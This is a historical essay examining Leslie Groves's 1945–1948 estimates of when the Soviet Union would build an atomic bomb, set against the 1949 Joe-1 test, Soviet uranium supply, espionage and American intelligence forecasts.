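# General Groves's forecast of a distant Soviet atomic bomb

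## What Groves predicted, and on what conditions

Leslie Groves (1896–1970) was the US Army engineer who directed the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme in which the United States, with British and Canadian partners, built the first atomic bombs. After the war he told officials, Congress and the public that another country would need many years to build one, perhaps twenty. The first Soviet atomic test, which Americans named Joe-1 after Joseph Stalin, took place on 29 August 1949, four years after the bombing of Hiroshima.

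In Atomic Archive's *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, Groves says he served in the Army from 1916 to 1948 and rose to lieutenant general. He oversaw the building of the Pentagon and took over the Manhattan Project in 1942. He ran the project until January 1947, when a civilian Atomic Energy Commission succeeded it, as Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes. *Time* later reported that he was a vice-president at Remington Rand.

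An atomic bomb needs fissile material, either uranium-235 or plutonium, whose atoms release energy when they split. Uranium-235 makes up less than 1 per cent of natural uranium, and the plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated it from the rest. The reactors at Hanford, Washington, turned some of the more common kind of uranium into plutonium. The Hiroshima bomb used uranium and the Nagasaki bomb used plutonium. Groves held that making this material was much harder than designing the bomb, and his forecasts are mostly about how long another country would take to make it.

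### The estimates in order

The earliest figures come from a meeting on atomic energy legislation in the Secretary of War's office on 28 September 1945. The historian Michael Gordin quotes the notes in *How Long Until Armageddon?*. Groves named Russia and estimated that it would need three years to develop the scientific knowledge, assuming that it ran the work efficiently and had German scientists to draw on. He estimated that the industrial side would take five years with a "major effort", or seven to ten at a normal peacetime pace.

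It isn't clear whether the five years cover the whole job. If the engineers have to wait for the scientists to finish their three years of work, the total is eight years, which gives September 1953. If the two kinds of work overlap, five years might be enough for everything, which gives September 1950. Groves's own experience supports the overlap, since he later told senators that his people had built the bomb with inadequate scientific knowledge and guessed wherever they could. But he also told them that another country would need about two years of basic science before it could sensibly start developing plants, which sounds more like a sequence. The notes summarize what he said, so their exact wording is weak evidence for either reading.

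Groves gave his next estimate to the House Committee on Military Affairs on 9 October. In the passage that Gordin quotes, he said that a country as powerful as the greatest ones left in the world, but with "no particular ideas", would take "from 5 to 20 years" to build a bomb. That range is so wide that it is hardly a forecast, but Groves said the timing would depend on how all-out the country's effort was and how far it "threw security to the winds".

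Groves gave the well-known figure on 29 November, in an exchange that the U.S. Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy (1945) printed in full. He said that a nation working in complete secrecy would probably need 15 to 20 years to produce a bomb, "more likely the latter". Without secrecy, and with a great deal of help from the United States, England and Switzerland, it would need five to seven years, probably seven. He included Switzerland because it made precision machinery.

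Secrecy made such a difference because it ruled out foreign suppliers. Senator Eugene Millikin suggested that the Americans would soon hear of any country buying up specialised machinery around the world, and Groves agreed. A country working in secret would therefore have to make everything itself, and the 15 to 20 years apply to that case. He used "help" to mean exact designs, specifications and metallurgical processes, "everything that a man has to know in order to do the job". The chairman, Brien McMahon, thought that a country with this help could finish in a good deal less than five to seven years. Groves said it could not unless the Americans also sent their own labour. He didn't consider a country that worked in secret and got American information through spies, as the Soviet Union did.

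Groves told the senators that he had already given the House the 15-to-20-year figure, but the House passage says 5 to 20. He may have given the longer range at some other point in that hearing. If he didn't, the discrepancy is still smaller than it looks, because the two Senate ranges, 5 to 7 and 15 to 20, fall at the two ends of the House range. In the seven weeks between the hearings, he seems to have split the single range into one estimate with help and one without, and then misremembered having given the House the split version.

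Groves also stopped naming Russia. In his Senate testimony he referred to "one nation", and when Senator Millard Tydings asked about the three or four leading countries, he declined to pick one, "for obvious reasons". Gordin writes "the Soviets" when paraphrasing the testimony. That is a fair inference, because Groves mentioned countries that "have had a wall around them", and Senator Tom Connally complained that anyone could work out by elimination which country they were discussing.

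McMahon pressed him on how much the numbers were worth. Was it a guess? Yes. A pure guess?

Groves replied that the 20 years was "my guess, based on my knowledge of what it took us," and that nobody had a better basis for guessing. He accepted that the guess was less reliable for countries he knew less about. But he thought it might just as easily be too short, and that the 20 years "should be 40 to 50". Some people who had been in these countries told him that the countries would never build a bomb.

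While Tydings was working out the American margin of safety that morning, Groves told him, without attaching any conditions, that "in any case" there would be at least five to seven years in which to settle the world's problems. Joe-1, the first Soviet atomic test, came three years and nine months later. A defender of Groves can cite the outside help the Soviet Union received to excuse his forecast of 15 to 20 years, which assumed a country without such help, but not to excuse the five-to-seven-year minimum.

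He was much more optimistic about his own side. The day before, Senator Arthur Vandenberg had asked how long he would need if he had to start again from scratch with only his experience. Groves said he would need about two years with full authority, compared with almost three the first time. If people interfered and proposed better processes, he said, it might take five to ten.

On 11 December 1945, Groves told a public meeting in Washington that the bomb was a problem for his listeners' grandchildren. When someone objected that almost all the scientists who had worked on it disagreed, he answered that the problem was one of engineering and that the scientists didn't understand it.

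Groves made his case in print in June 1948, in a *Saturday Evening Post* article called "The Atom General Answers His Critics". *The Principal Uncertainty*, a history of American atomic intelligence (Houghton, 2013), quotes from it. Groves wrote that the Soviet Union could not have built a bomb in less than a decade even if the Americans had sent it the complete blueprints on V-J Day, the day of Japan's surrender in August 1945. In the Senate he had allowed five to seven years for a country with full American information. The two estimates aren't exactly comparable, because the Senate one also assumed access to Swiss machine tools. Still, his figure had risen after nearly three years in which the Soviet Union could have been working on a bomb.

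### The dates against Joe-1

The table converts each statement into a forecast date. It counts from the day Groves spoke, except for the 1948 article, where the decade runs from V-J Day. Errors are in whole years, and every forecast date falls after the Soviet test.

| Statement | Condition | Implied date | Error against August 1949 |
|---|---|---|---|
| War Department, 28 September 1945: 5 years | Major effort, science and industry overlapping | September 1950 | 1 year |
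| The same, read as 3 + 5 years | Major effort, industry after science | September 1953 | 4 years |
| The same meeting: 7 to 10 years | Peacetime pace, overlapping | September 1952 to September 1955 | 3 to 6 years |
| The same, read as 3 + 7 to 10 years | Peacetime pace, industry after science | September 1955 to September 1958 | 6 to 9 years |
| House, 9 October 1945: 5 to 20 years | Depends on effort and secrecy | October 1950 to October 1965 | 1 to 16 years |
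| Senate, 29 November 1945: 15 to 20 years | Complete secrecy | November 1960 to November 1965 | 11 to 16 years |
| Senate, same day: 5 to 7 years | No secrecy; American, British and Swiss help | November 1950 to November 1952 | 1 to 3 years |
| Senate, same day: 40 to 50 years | If his guess was too short | November 1985 to November 1995 | 36 to 46 years |
| Washington, 11 December 1945: "grandchildren" | None | None given | Not calculable |
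| *Saturday Evening Post*, June 1948: at least 10 years | Complete blueprints on V-J Day | August 1955 or later | 6 years or more |

The Soviet Union did make a major effort, and the September forecast for that case was off by between one and four years, a respectable result for a guess about a closed country. Groves gave that forecast to officials in a private meeting. Congress and the public heard the larger numbers, and later accounts sometimes raised them and left out the conditions. Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, gives the prediction as simply 20 years. An article in Time's *Science* pages wrongly has Groves telling the senators "20 to 60 years".

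### What other people forecast

Some of Groves's critics were no more accurate than he had been in September. Leo Szilard, the physicist who was his chief antagonist on the project, told the House committee on 18 October 1945 that a Soviet bomb might take six years, or until 1951. In their 1946 essay "How Close Is the Danger?", the physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz assessed incentives, scientific talent, technology, starting point and access to uranium in Russia, France, China, Argentina, Sweden and Switzerland. They estimated five years, which also meant 1951. Both forecasts were about two years too late.

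Other forecasts were more accurate. Houghton reports that in June 1945, before anyone had tested a bomb, the Franck Committee, a group of Manhattan Project scientists in Chicago, allowed the Soviet Union three or four years at most, which points to a date between June 1948 and June 1949. Harrison Brown, a chemist who had worked on plutonium, warned early in 1946 that the American monopoly might be over in three years. Irving Langmuir of General Electric, a Nobel laureate in chemistry who had visited the Soviet Union in the summer of 1945, gave the Senate committee an estimate of three years. By March 1946 his estimate was three to four years, according to Chronicle (Levin)'s newspaper report *America and Russia Could Wipe Each Other Out* (1946), and Joe-1 falls inside that range.

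In September 1945, about 300 scientists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, signed a memorandum that gave no estimate more precise than "within a few years". They argued that the American timetable was a poor guide because the Americans had spent years not knowing whether a bomb would work, and Hiroshima had since shown everyone that it did.

The long forecasts came from people of equal standing. Arthur Compton, who had directed the project's laboratory in Chicago, told a reporter in 1948 that the Soviet Union needed at least four more years and that he wouldn't be surprised if it had no bomb before 1970. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of Los Alamos, wrote in a letter in April 1948 that the Soviet Union would not have a bomb "for a long time to come". When the letter was read to him at his security hearing in 1954, he said, "This was a bad guess." According to Houghton,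 President Truman thought that the Soviet Union would never match the American achievement.

Gordin finds that people with more secret information tended to predict longer delays, while less informed guesses came closer. Groves knew more than anyone about the whole undertaking, including how much of the world's known uranium was in American and British hands. Compton and Oppenheimer each knew large parts of it. But this is only a tendency, and it rests on a handful of people. Bethe had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, and Szilard and Glenn Seaborg, a co-discoverer of plutonium, both sat on the Franck Committee. All three had plenty of secret information and still predicted short delays. However, none of them had run the construction of the plants. The forecasts were also made at different times. Compton and Oppenheimer were writing in 1948, when even "four years" meant 1952, while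 most of the short forecasts date from 1945 and 1946.

Gordin also points out that forecasters rarely said what they meant by having the bomb. They could mean knowing how to make one, running a reactor, producing fissile material, testing a device, or holding a stockpile with the aircraft to deliver it. Groves, for example, told the Senate committee how long a nation would take to "catch up and produce a bomb", and a moment later described this as "catching up with us to where we stand today". In November 1945 the Americans had a whole industry, with Oak Ridge and Hanford both running, while Joe-1 was one explosion. Some of his error may come from that difference, though he never drew the distinction.

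On 10 December 1945 Vandenberg wrote that Russia could "work out this atom science in perhaps two years". He may have been repeating Groves, who eleven days earlier had told the Senate committee on which Vandenberg sat that other nations could catch up on the basic science in about two years. If so, he was not rejecting Groves's forecast or predicting a Soviet bomb too early. By April 1946 Vandenberg was writing that the secret would probably last no more than five years.

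Five years was the most common forecast of the period for a Soviet bomb. Gordin thinks the agreement gave people false comfort, because they had reached the number by different and sometimes contradictory arguments. People who said five years in 1945 were still saying it in 1947 and 1949, each time counting from the day they spoke.

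## The argument from Soviet industry

Groves based his estimates on industrial capacity. He told the U.S. Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy that if he had to repeat the Manhattan Project in another country, his main worry would be the plants that made the fissile material, not the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. Even with American industry behind it, he said, the project had spent long periods "over the edge on the failure side".

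Groves conceded that another country could match the science in about two years if it spent heavily, put its best people on the job and had mechanics build the apparatus instead of professors. He expected the trouble to start when it tried to build the plants. At Hanford the chemical company DuPont had used more than 10,000 subcontractors, each supplying something different. Groves thought at least half of them had needed special know-how, some of which took American industry over 18 months to learn. One manufacturer received an order for about a hundred times as much of his product as an ordinary plant used in a year, and wrote back that the government was throwing its money away. Groves said Hanford would not have worked without that quantity.

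A small plant that ran well would not help much either. The engineers had learned little about Hanford from the pilot reactor at Oak Ridge. Groves also said that nothing was harder to get than competent management, at junior levels as well as at the top.

Senator Bourke Hickenlooper asked whether a country could use slave labour. Groves replied that the Japanese had put American prisoners of war to work in a machine shop and found forced labour useless for anything beyond jobs like shovelling dirt. In a complicated plant, he said, one man could turn a valve and turn it back, and nobody would know without a great deal of recording equipment.

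Finally, Groves didn't think anyone had started in earnest. Other nations were "still talking and still working in their laboratories", much as Germany had done from 1939 until the end of the war.

### What American companies told him

Groves relied partly on American businessmen for his view of Soviet industry. On 21 May 1945, eight weeks before the first atomic test, he telephoned G. W. Read of DuPont and asked how long the Soviet Union would need to build a plant like Hanford. According to the transcript, which Houghton quotes, Read thought the Russians wouldn't live long enough to build one, even with the exact American blueprints. He was thinking of an ammonia plant that DuPont had built in Moscow, where unskilled mechanics had let the machinery "pound itself to death" and DuPont had struggled to find people who could run the place.

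On 1 June Groves attended a meeting of the Interim Committee, which advised Secretary of War Henry Stimson on atomic policy. The guests were four executives whose companies had worked on the bomb project. Stimson asked each of them how long the Soviet Union would take to reproduce what his company had built.

Walter Carpenter, the president of DuPont, said that Hanford had taken 27 months from the day the company received the basic plans. He estimated that the Soviet Union would need at least four or five years, assuming that it had the plans too. Westinghouse had made the equipment for the Oak Ridge plant that separated uranium-235 with magnets. Its George Bucher thought that the Soviet Union might have a pilot plant in nine months with the help of captured German technicians, but would need at least three years to get a full plant running. James White of Tennessee Eastman gave no figure,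 but he doubted that Soviet factories could make the special ceramics, vacuum tubes and stainless steels precisely enough for the process to work at all.

James Rafferty of Union Carbide was the most pessimistic about Soviet chances. His company ran the gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, which pumped uranium gas through millions of very fine barriers. The lighter uranium-235 gets through slightly faster, so the gas becomes richer in it at each step. Rafferty estimated that a country without the American knowledge would need at least ten years, half of them for the barrier alone. He thought the Soviet Union would still need at least three years if it got all the secrets, by espionage or otherwise.

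All of these figures are shorter than 15 to 20 years. They are estimates for plants, and most are minimums, so they don't directly contradict Groves. But a country needs only one of these plants to make a bomb, and Carpenter's five years plus two for the science comes to seven. Carpenter assumed that the Soviet Union would take about twice as long as DuPont. Groves's 15 to 20 years is five to seven times the "almost 3" that he said the whole American project had taken, and nobody at the meeting had suggested that the Soviet Union would be that much slower.

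Houghton writes that Groves became more confident of a delay of over a decade as each man testified. The order of events makes this doubtful. In September, after hearing all four men, Groves told the War Department that the industrial work would take five years with a major effort. He gave the estimate of 15 to 20 years two months later, with the secrecy condition attached. Of the four, only Rafferty had said anything to suggest it.

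The evidence about Soviet workmanship was also thin. Read was generalising from one prewar chemical plant, and Soviet factories had since built tens of thousands of tanks. According to Houghton, Groves also had the German example in mind, and reasoned that if one of the strongest industries in the world couldn't support a bomb project, a weaker one surely couldn't. But Groves himself told the senators that Germany had never got beyond the laboratory stage. Since Germany hadn't made the attempt, its example is little evidence about whether a determined country would succeed.

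### McMahon's cross-examination

McMahon got Groves to admit that the estimate was a guess, then challenged his reasoning. Surely, he said, no country of any size was holding back, if only for prestige. Groves answered that he had no information that any country was pursuing the bomb nearly as vigorously as the United States. His lack of information was weak evidence about the Soviet Union because, as Gordin notes, the United States had no agents there.

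Groves and McMahon also argued about cost. McMahon recalled people saying that neither the Kaiser nor Hitler could afford a war. Groves conceded the point about money but not about what he called economic power, meaning factories, raw materials and labour. He had no doubt that countries would go through with the project if they decided to, and then it was "just a question of how soon they can". But they would have to consider how far to cut their people's rations, and perhaps how much to borrow from the United States to build the plants "with which to attack us".

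McMahon's best questions were about the two years that Groves said he would need to build a bomb again from nothing. McMahon asked whether it would be quicker if the builders ignored safety, used flimsy sheds, built no new city and stuck to the one process that they knew was best. Groves allowed that ignoring safety might save some time, but said that flimsy sheds wouldn't, because the work had to be clean. He said that using a single process would lengthen the two years to three, or possibly four. He wouldn't explain why in an open hearing, but the reason was probably that by 1945 the Oak Ridge plants worked as a chain, with one partly enriching the uranium for the next.

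So Groves thought that Americans who remembered how they had built the bomb but had thrown away their notebooks would need three to four years to build it again by one process. The Soviet Union built its first bomb in four years, also by one process.

### The Soviet timetable

Soviet physicists had a good start. *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (Shamberg, 2001) describes several institutes that worked on nuclear physics before the war. The Radium Institute in Leningrad had Europe's first cyclotron, a machine for accelerating particles, and was producing intense beams with it by 1937. Igor Kurchatov, who had run the nuclear physics department at another Leningrad institute, took charge of a small bomb project in 1943. When Groves allowed two years for other countries to catch up on the science, Kurchatov's team had already been working for longer than that.

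On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin put the project under a special committee chaired by Lavrenti Beria, his secret police chief. The committee was three months old when Groves told the senators that nobody was making a determined effort. Shamberg, an economist who had worked in the Soviet system, says the bomb became the state's first priority and that hundreds of research institutes, design bureaus and factories worked on it.

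Kurchatov's first reactor started up in Moscow on Christmas Day 1946. A larger reactor, built to make plutonium, started up in June 1948 at Chelyabinsk-40, a secret city in the Urals. A chemical plant began extracting the plutonium at the end of that year.

| Step | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| First chain reaction | 2 December 1942 | 25 December 1946 |
| First large plutonium reactor | September 1944 | June 1948 |
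| First test | 16 July 1945 | 29 August 1949 |
| Chain reaction to test | 2 years 7 months | 2 years 8 months |

The United States and the Soviet Union took almost exactly the same time to get from a first chain reaction to a first test. The Soviet Union was quicker to build the large reactor but slower to turn its plutonium into a bomb. Carpenter's minimum of four years to build a plant like Hanford was too long, because the Urals complex had both its reactor and its chemical plant about three years and four months after Stalin's decision. However, the complex had only one reactor to Hanford's three, so the comparison slightly overstates the Soviet builders' speed.

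Groves was right that running such plants is hard. Early in 1949 the operators at Chelyabinsk-40 had to shut the reactor down for about two months, unload the uranium and replace corroded tubes, and many of them received heavy doses of radiation. Groves, or at least Rafferty, was also right about the difficulty of separating uranium-235. Soviet engineers had so much trouble with gaseous diffusion that the country didn't test a bomb containing highly enriched uranium until October 1951, but it didn't need enriched uranium for its first bomb, which used plutonium.

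The Soviet Union built the bomb without a network like DuPont's 10,000 subcontractors. Gordin argues that the obstacles Groves named were real, and that the shortage of uranium, the run-down heavy industry and the needs of civilians slowed the project most. But Groves left out Stalin, who could force the whole economy towards the bomb while the population went short, and could strip central and eastern Europe of industrial equipment. Groves had mentioned cutting rations, but as something that might make a government hesitate.

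Forced labour mattered in a way he hadn't discussed. Prisoners did much of the construction in the Urals, and salaried staff ran the reactor. His point about the valve may well be correct, but the Soviet Union used prisoners mainly for work he agreed they could do. After Joe-1, two American commentators, Bernard Brodie and Eugene Rabinowitch, suggested that the Soviet Union had also saved effort by leaving out safety equipment. The injuries at Chelyabinsk-40 make that believable, but it's hard to say how many months it saved.

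### The Smyth Report, the Germans and the spies

Many Americans preferred to attribute Joe-1 to outside help. According to Houghton, when Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy questioned the director of the CIA about the test in October 1949, he and the committee members offered six explanations, none of which was the skill of Soviet scientists.

One was the Smyth Report, an official account of the Manhattan Project by the physicist Henry Smyth, which the American government had published on 12 August 1945. Groves had wanted it to set out what people could and couldn't talk about. He later said that ten graduate students with one or two very able supervisors could have put it together. James Conant, a senior science administrator, told Stimson before its release that anyone could get the same information in under three months. If they were right, it saved the Soviet Union very little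 research. It may have been more useful as a guide to which methods had worked. But Groves had told the senators that the choice of method was probably less important now "because people know that we were successful", which Hiroshima had already shown.

Another popular explanation for the Soviet bomb was help from captured Germans. *The New York Times* reported the day after the announcement that about 200 German scientists had taken jobs in the Soviet Union. Samuel Goudsmit, who had been scientific chief of the wartime American mission that investigated German bomb work, knew how little the Germans had achieved. He wrote that December that the Russians had built their bomb "all by themselves". This was slightly overstated, because a group under the German chemist Nikolaus Riehl helped to produce the pure uranium metal that the reactors needed, which was a bottleneck. Other Germans worked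 on separating uranium-235, but Joe-1 was a plutonium bomb and did not use their work.

Espionage is the serious candidate. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, and Theodore Hall, a young American physicist there, separately gave Soviet intelligence descriptions of the plutonium bomb. Joe-1 was a copy of the one that the Americans dropped on Nagasaki. Historians usually estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union one or two years. David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), thought that it could have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence about the American one. The date of the second Soviet test, in September 1951, fits that estimate, because the bomb was a Soviet design. (The fit isn't perfect evidence, since the designers had learned from building the copy.)

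The spies partly broke the secrecy condition, since the Soviet Union worked in secret but still had help. Groves never made a forecast for that case. His estimate of five to seven years doesn't fit it either, because it assumed American know-how for the whole undertaking and foreign machinery as well. Fuchs did pass on some information about gaseous diffusion, but the most valuable thing he and Hall supplied was the design of the bomb, which Groves considered the easier part of the job. The Soviet case therefore falls between his two estimates, and the Soviet Union built its bomb sooner than either.

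Groves's estimate of 15 to 20 years still looks too long if Soviet espionage is excluded. By the later of Holloway's dates, the Soviet Union would have needed about seven years from 1945 to build a bomb unaided. That is about eight years less than the low end of Groves's estimate, and the same time he allowed for a country with American, British and Swiss help.

Groves also argued in his 1948 article that even complete blueprints would not be enough, so by his own reasoning espionage does not excuse his forecast. The gaseous diffusion plant alone had 12,000 construction drawings, he wrote, and the full set for Oak Ridge would weigh more than 230 tons. He joked that Soviet scientists would waste a couple of years looking for the trick that some American had hidden in the plans. If the Soviet Union would still have lacked a bomb until 1955 with all those drawings, the information from Fuchs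 and Hall can't explain why it had one in 1949. Groves was also not inclined to exaggerate what every spy had achieved. At Oppenheimer's security hearing in 1954, he rated the atomic information in the case of Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, whom the United States had executed for espionage conspiracy the year before, as of minor value.

Gordin notes that Groves, who knew more than any other forecaster about Soviet spying on the project, seems not to have considered it in his estimates. But by Groves's reasoning, considering it wouldn't have changed them much, because he thought the hard part was the factories, which spies couldn't provide.

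### Was it mirror-imaging?

Houghton calls Groves's mistake a classic case of mirror-imaging, which means assuming that a rival will do something the way one's own side did. This is largely right, because Groves based his guess on the American experience and kept describing the task in terms of American subcontractors, managers and drawings. He treated DuPont's network of suppliers as a requirement for making plutonium, but it was only the American way of getting the parts, and Soviet ministries could order factories to make them.

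But the charge needs qualifying, because the Soviet Union did copy the Americans in most technical respects. It built graphite reactors, made plutonium in a remote secret city and tested a replica of an American bomb. The Americans had taken about three and a half years by Gordin's count. A forecaster who assumed that the Soviet Union would take just as long would have predicted a bomb for early 1949, about six months too early. Groves's error came from the extra time he added for Soviet backwardness. He had little evidence for the amount beyond an ammonia plant and the opinions of the men who had built Hanford and Oak Ridge.

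## The argument from scarce uranium

In public, Groves defended his forecast by talking about factories, but he had another reason for confidence that he kept secret. During his testimony on 29 November 1945, Senator Thomas Hart noticed that Groves hadn't mentioned raw materials and asked whether he had anything to add. "Not in an open hearing," Groves replied, according to the transcript of the U.S. Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy. He then warned the reporters behind him not to read anything into his refusal, saying it did "not really mean I know the answer".

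Groves knew a good deal about uranium supplies. He chaired the Combined Development Trust, which the American and British governments had set up to gain control of the world's uranium and thorium, another possible raw material for atomic energy. Four days after the hearing, he sent the Trust's findings to Robert Patterson, the Secretary of War, in *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman* (Groves, 1945). He asked for the highest secrecy, even from Americans who "might be tempted to profit by the information".

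It is unclear how much of Groves's estimate of 15 to 20 years depended on a shortage of uranium. When Senator Tydings asked how long a leading country would need to build a bomb, he told Groves to assume that it had the material, and Groves gave his usual figures. Taken literally, the public forecast considered only industrial capacity, and a shortage of ore would have lengthened the delay.

### What the Trust counted

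Groves wrote in the memorandum that the Trust's group of nations controlled 97 per cent of the world's uranium output. He counted only output "from presently producing countries", so the figure did not measure the group's share of all the uranium in the ground.

His figures for ore in the ground were less reassuring. He estimated that the British Empire held 60 per cent of the large deposits of lower-grade ore that companies could soon develop commercially, all of it in South Africa, and that Sweden held the rest. He also considered low-grade deposits that a country might develop in ten years or more "if no consideration is given to costs". The Trust's group had only 35 per cent of these, in the United States and India, and Russia and Argentina had the other 65 per cent.

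Groves thought that only Russia, and possibly Sweden, had enough ore and industry to challenge the Trust soon. He discounted Russia because its ore was "far inferior" and it probably couldn't use that ore "unless costs of production are completely disregarded".

The uranium argument depended on that exception. A mining company leaves poor ore in the ground when the uranium would sell for less than it costs to extract, but a government that badly wants a bomb can ignore the price. McMahon had told Groves as much in the Senate four days earlier, and Groves had conceded that money alone would not stop a country. By the Trust's own figures, Stalin had plenty of uranium if he was willing to pay to extract it.

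The Soviet Union didn't need much uranium to start with. Groves considered 100 tons of uranium and thorium the smallest practicable working stock for an atomic project. In *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, the CIA historian Steury (2005) defines high-grade ore as at least 50 per cent uranium and writes that the Soviet Union often had to use ore with 1 or 2 per cent. At 1 per cent, miners have to dig up and process at least 10,000 tons of ore to get 100 tons of uranium, compared with 200 tons at 50 per cent. The uranium would be very expensive, but 10,000 tons of ore isn't much to dig for a country with a large coal industry.

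Groves acknowledged some of the gaps in his knowledge. He called all the figures rough approximations, ruled out complete control of the world's supply, and expected prospectors to find more uranium in places such as China and Portuguese West Africa. But he didn't mention Czechoslovakia or the German region of Saxony, both of which Soviet armies had reached in 1945. He also didn't mention the uranium Germany had stockpiled during the war.

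### Where the Soviet uranium came from

The Soviet project did begin very short of uranium. Oleynikov (2000), in *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project*, found that Kurchatov's laboratory had only seven tons of uranium oxide by May 1945. The laboratory's first reactor would need 46 tons of uranium.

A little of the early Soviet supply came from the United States. In January 1943 a Soviet purchasing agent ordered more than 450 pounds of uranium compounds under Lend-Lease, the American programme of wartime aid to allies. Officials refused at first because uranium was on a list of critical materials, but Groves intervened to let the order through. He thought a refusal would hint at the American project, and he hoped to track the shipment to the Soviet laboratory. That spring the Soviet Union bought about 300 kilograms of compounds and 10 kilograms of metal. Congress later held an inquiry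 into the sale, but the purchase made little difference to the Soviet project, which needed hundreds of tons of uranium.

Germany was a far more important source. The Auer company had made uranium metal at Oranienburg, north of Berlin, and Allied bombers had attacked the plant before Soviet troops could take it. Soviet searchers still found nearly 100 tons of fairly pure uranium oxide there. Two physicists, Yuli Khariton and Isaak Kikoin, went looking for another consignment after finding paperwork for it in Berlin. A company manager told Soviet interrogators that it was in a town called Neustadt, but the Soviet zone had ten towns of that name. The physicists searched nine of them before finding more than 100 tons of uranium oxide in the tenth, in barrels at a leather tannery.

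In 1946 Kurchatov put the total taken from Germany at 300 tons of uranium oxide and other compounds. Uranium oxide is about 85 per cent uranium by weight, so this came to roughly 250 tons of uranium. The Moscow reactor used 46 tons and the first load of the plutonium reactor in the Urals used 150 tons, so the German stock could supply both, as Oleynikov concludes. It was also more than twice Groves's minimum working stock, and the Soviet Union had it months before he wrote his memorandum. Some of Germany's uranium had come from the Belgian Congo, the Manhattan Project's main supplier.

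Meanwhile, the Soviet Union was opening mines. The first, at Taboshar in Tajikistan, was producing a few tons of concentrate a year by May 1943. Beria later sent prisoners to work in the Central Asian mines. After the war the Soviet Union also took uranium from Saxony, from the old Czechoslovak mines at Joachimsthal, and from Bulgaria and Poland. The table gives the rounded output of these mines in tons of uranium.

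| Year | Soviet Union | East Germany | Czechoslovakia | Bulgaria and Poland | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| 1946 | 50 | 15 | 18 | 27 | 110 |
| 1947 | 129 | 150 | 49 | 10 | 338 |
| 1948 | 182 | 321 | 103 | 28 | 634 |
| 1949 | 279 | 768 | 147 | 74 | 1,267 |

About two-thirds of the uranium mined for the Soviet project up to the end of 1948 came from outside the Soviet Union. Besides being wrong about cost, Groves compared the Trust's ore only with Russia's, when most of the Soviet supply was going to come from countries that the Soviet Union occupied or dominated.

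### How much the shortage mattered

The premise was partly right. According to Khariton, Kurchatov believed the German uranium saved the project a year, and the mining figures make this plausible. By the end of 1946 all the mines had produced about 125 tons, much of it probably late in the year, and chemists still had to purify it and turn it into metal. Without the German stock, Kurchatov could hardly have started a reactor with 46 tons of uranium that December and had another 150 tons ready for the Urals by June 1948.

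A year's delay would have put the first Soviet test in August 1950. That is within weeks of the shortest reading of Groves's September 1945 estimate, and still at least ten years earlier than his forecast for a country working in secret. The shortage was probably worst before the summer of 1945, when Stalin wasn't yet treating the bomb as urgent, so more ore might not have sped up the project much.

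### ORE's forecasts

The assumption that uranium was scarce outlasted Groves's command. Early in 1947 his foreign intelligence section moved intact into the Central Intelligence Group, which became the CIA later that year. The section's scientists and engineers tracked the Soviet project for the Office of Reports and Estimates (ORE). The table lists their forecasts, which Steury collected.

| Date of estimate | Earliest date for a Soviet bomb | Probable date |
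|---|---|---|
| 31 October 1946 | 1950 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| 1 June 1947 | January 1950 | None given |
| 15 December 1947 | 1951 | None given, but "doubtful" before 1953 |
| July 1948 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |

The last of these went out five days before Joe-1. Steury concludes that ORE's forecasts became more precise and less accurate. This is fair for the probable date, which settled at the latest date in the original range. The earliest possible date moved back and forth and ended up ten months after the actual test.

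ORE's forecast was much closer than Groves's longest ones. Its probable date was nearly four years late, while his 15 to 20 years were 11 to 16 years too long. But the reasoning was similar, because ORE's analysts estimated Soviet uranium from known geology, as the Trust had done, and based their timetable on the American project. In *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, a July 1948 memorandum to President Truman, CIA director Hillenkoetter (1948) admitted that his analysts still had to rely on American, British and Canadian experience to make projections from their information.

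The analysts had little other evidence. Soviet scientists had stopped publishing on atomic energy, and the secret police ran the plants. Prewar geological surveys at least looked like hard data. Analysts thought the lack of rich ore would cancel out any help the Soviet Union got from German scientists or spies. The British Joint Intelligence Committee also based its forecast of a bomb by January 1951 mainly on this shortage. Steury thinks the analysts should have taken the Germans more seriously, but bases this on the mistaken claim that Werner Heisenberg, their leading atomic physicist, had been on the verge of building a bomb. Lowenhaupt's *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent*, which Steury cites for this claim, states that the Germans had not yet achieved a chain reaction.

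The analysts also had some confidence in American export controls, which had covered vacuum pumps since April 1946. In March 1948 they judged that Soviet atomic plants were running close to capacity because they lacked laboratory equipment. Steury suspects that this belief helped push the forecast towards 1953.

### Calcium from Bitterfeld

The analysts had good evidence that their uranium figures were too low. One of them, Henry Lowenhaupt, told the story a quarter of a century later in *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium*, which begins with a chemical engineer who came forward in Berlin in December 1946. The engineer's plant at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, had just begun making 500 kilograms of calcium metal a day for the Soviet Union. By mid-January the Americans knew that the Soviet order was for 30 tons a month and required calcium so pure that it had to be distilled.

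Calcium can turn uranium compounds into metal by pulling the oxygen or fluorine away from the uranium. The metal for a reactor has to be extremely pure, since even traces of boron absorb neutrons and can stop the chain reaction. The Soviet specification for distilled calcium allowed less than one part per million of boron.

The analysts then looked for innocent explanations. During the war Bitterfeld had made about five tons a month of much less pure calcium metal for the radio industry, and American firms made only three to five tons a year for non-atomic customers. No such customer needed 30 tons of distilled calcium a month. In July 1947 a source inside the plant supplied papers for three railway wagons of calcium bound for Elektrostal, the town near Moscow where Nikolaus Riehl's group was making uranium metal. Tests on samples later that year showed that the calcium was good enough for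 making reactor fuel.

Lowenhaupt estimated that 30 tons of calcium would make 60 tons of uranium metal. In theory, a ton of calcium can produce almost three tons of uranium, so his figure of two tons allows for waste. At 60 tons a month, a factory could produce the first load of the Urals reactor in two and a half months.

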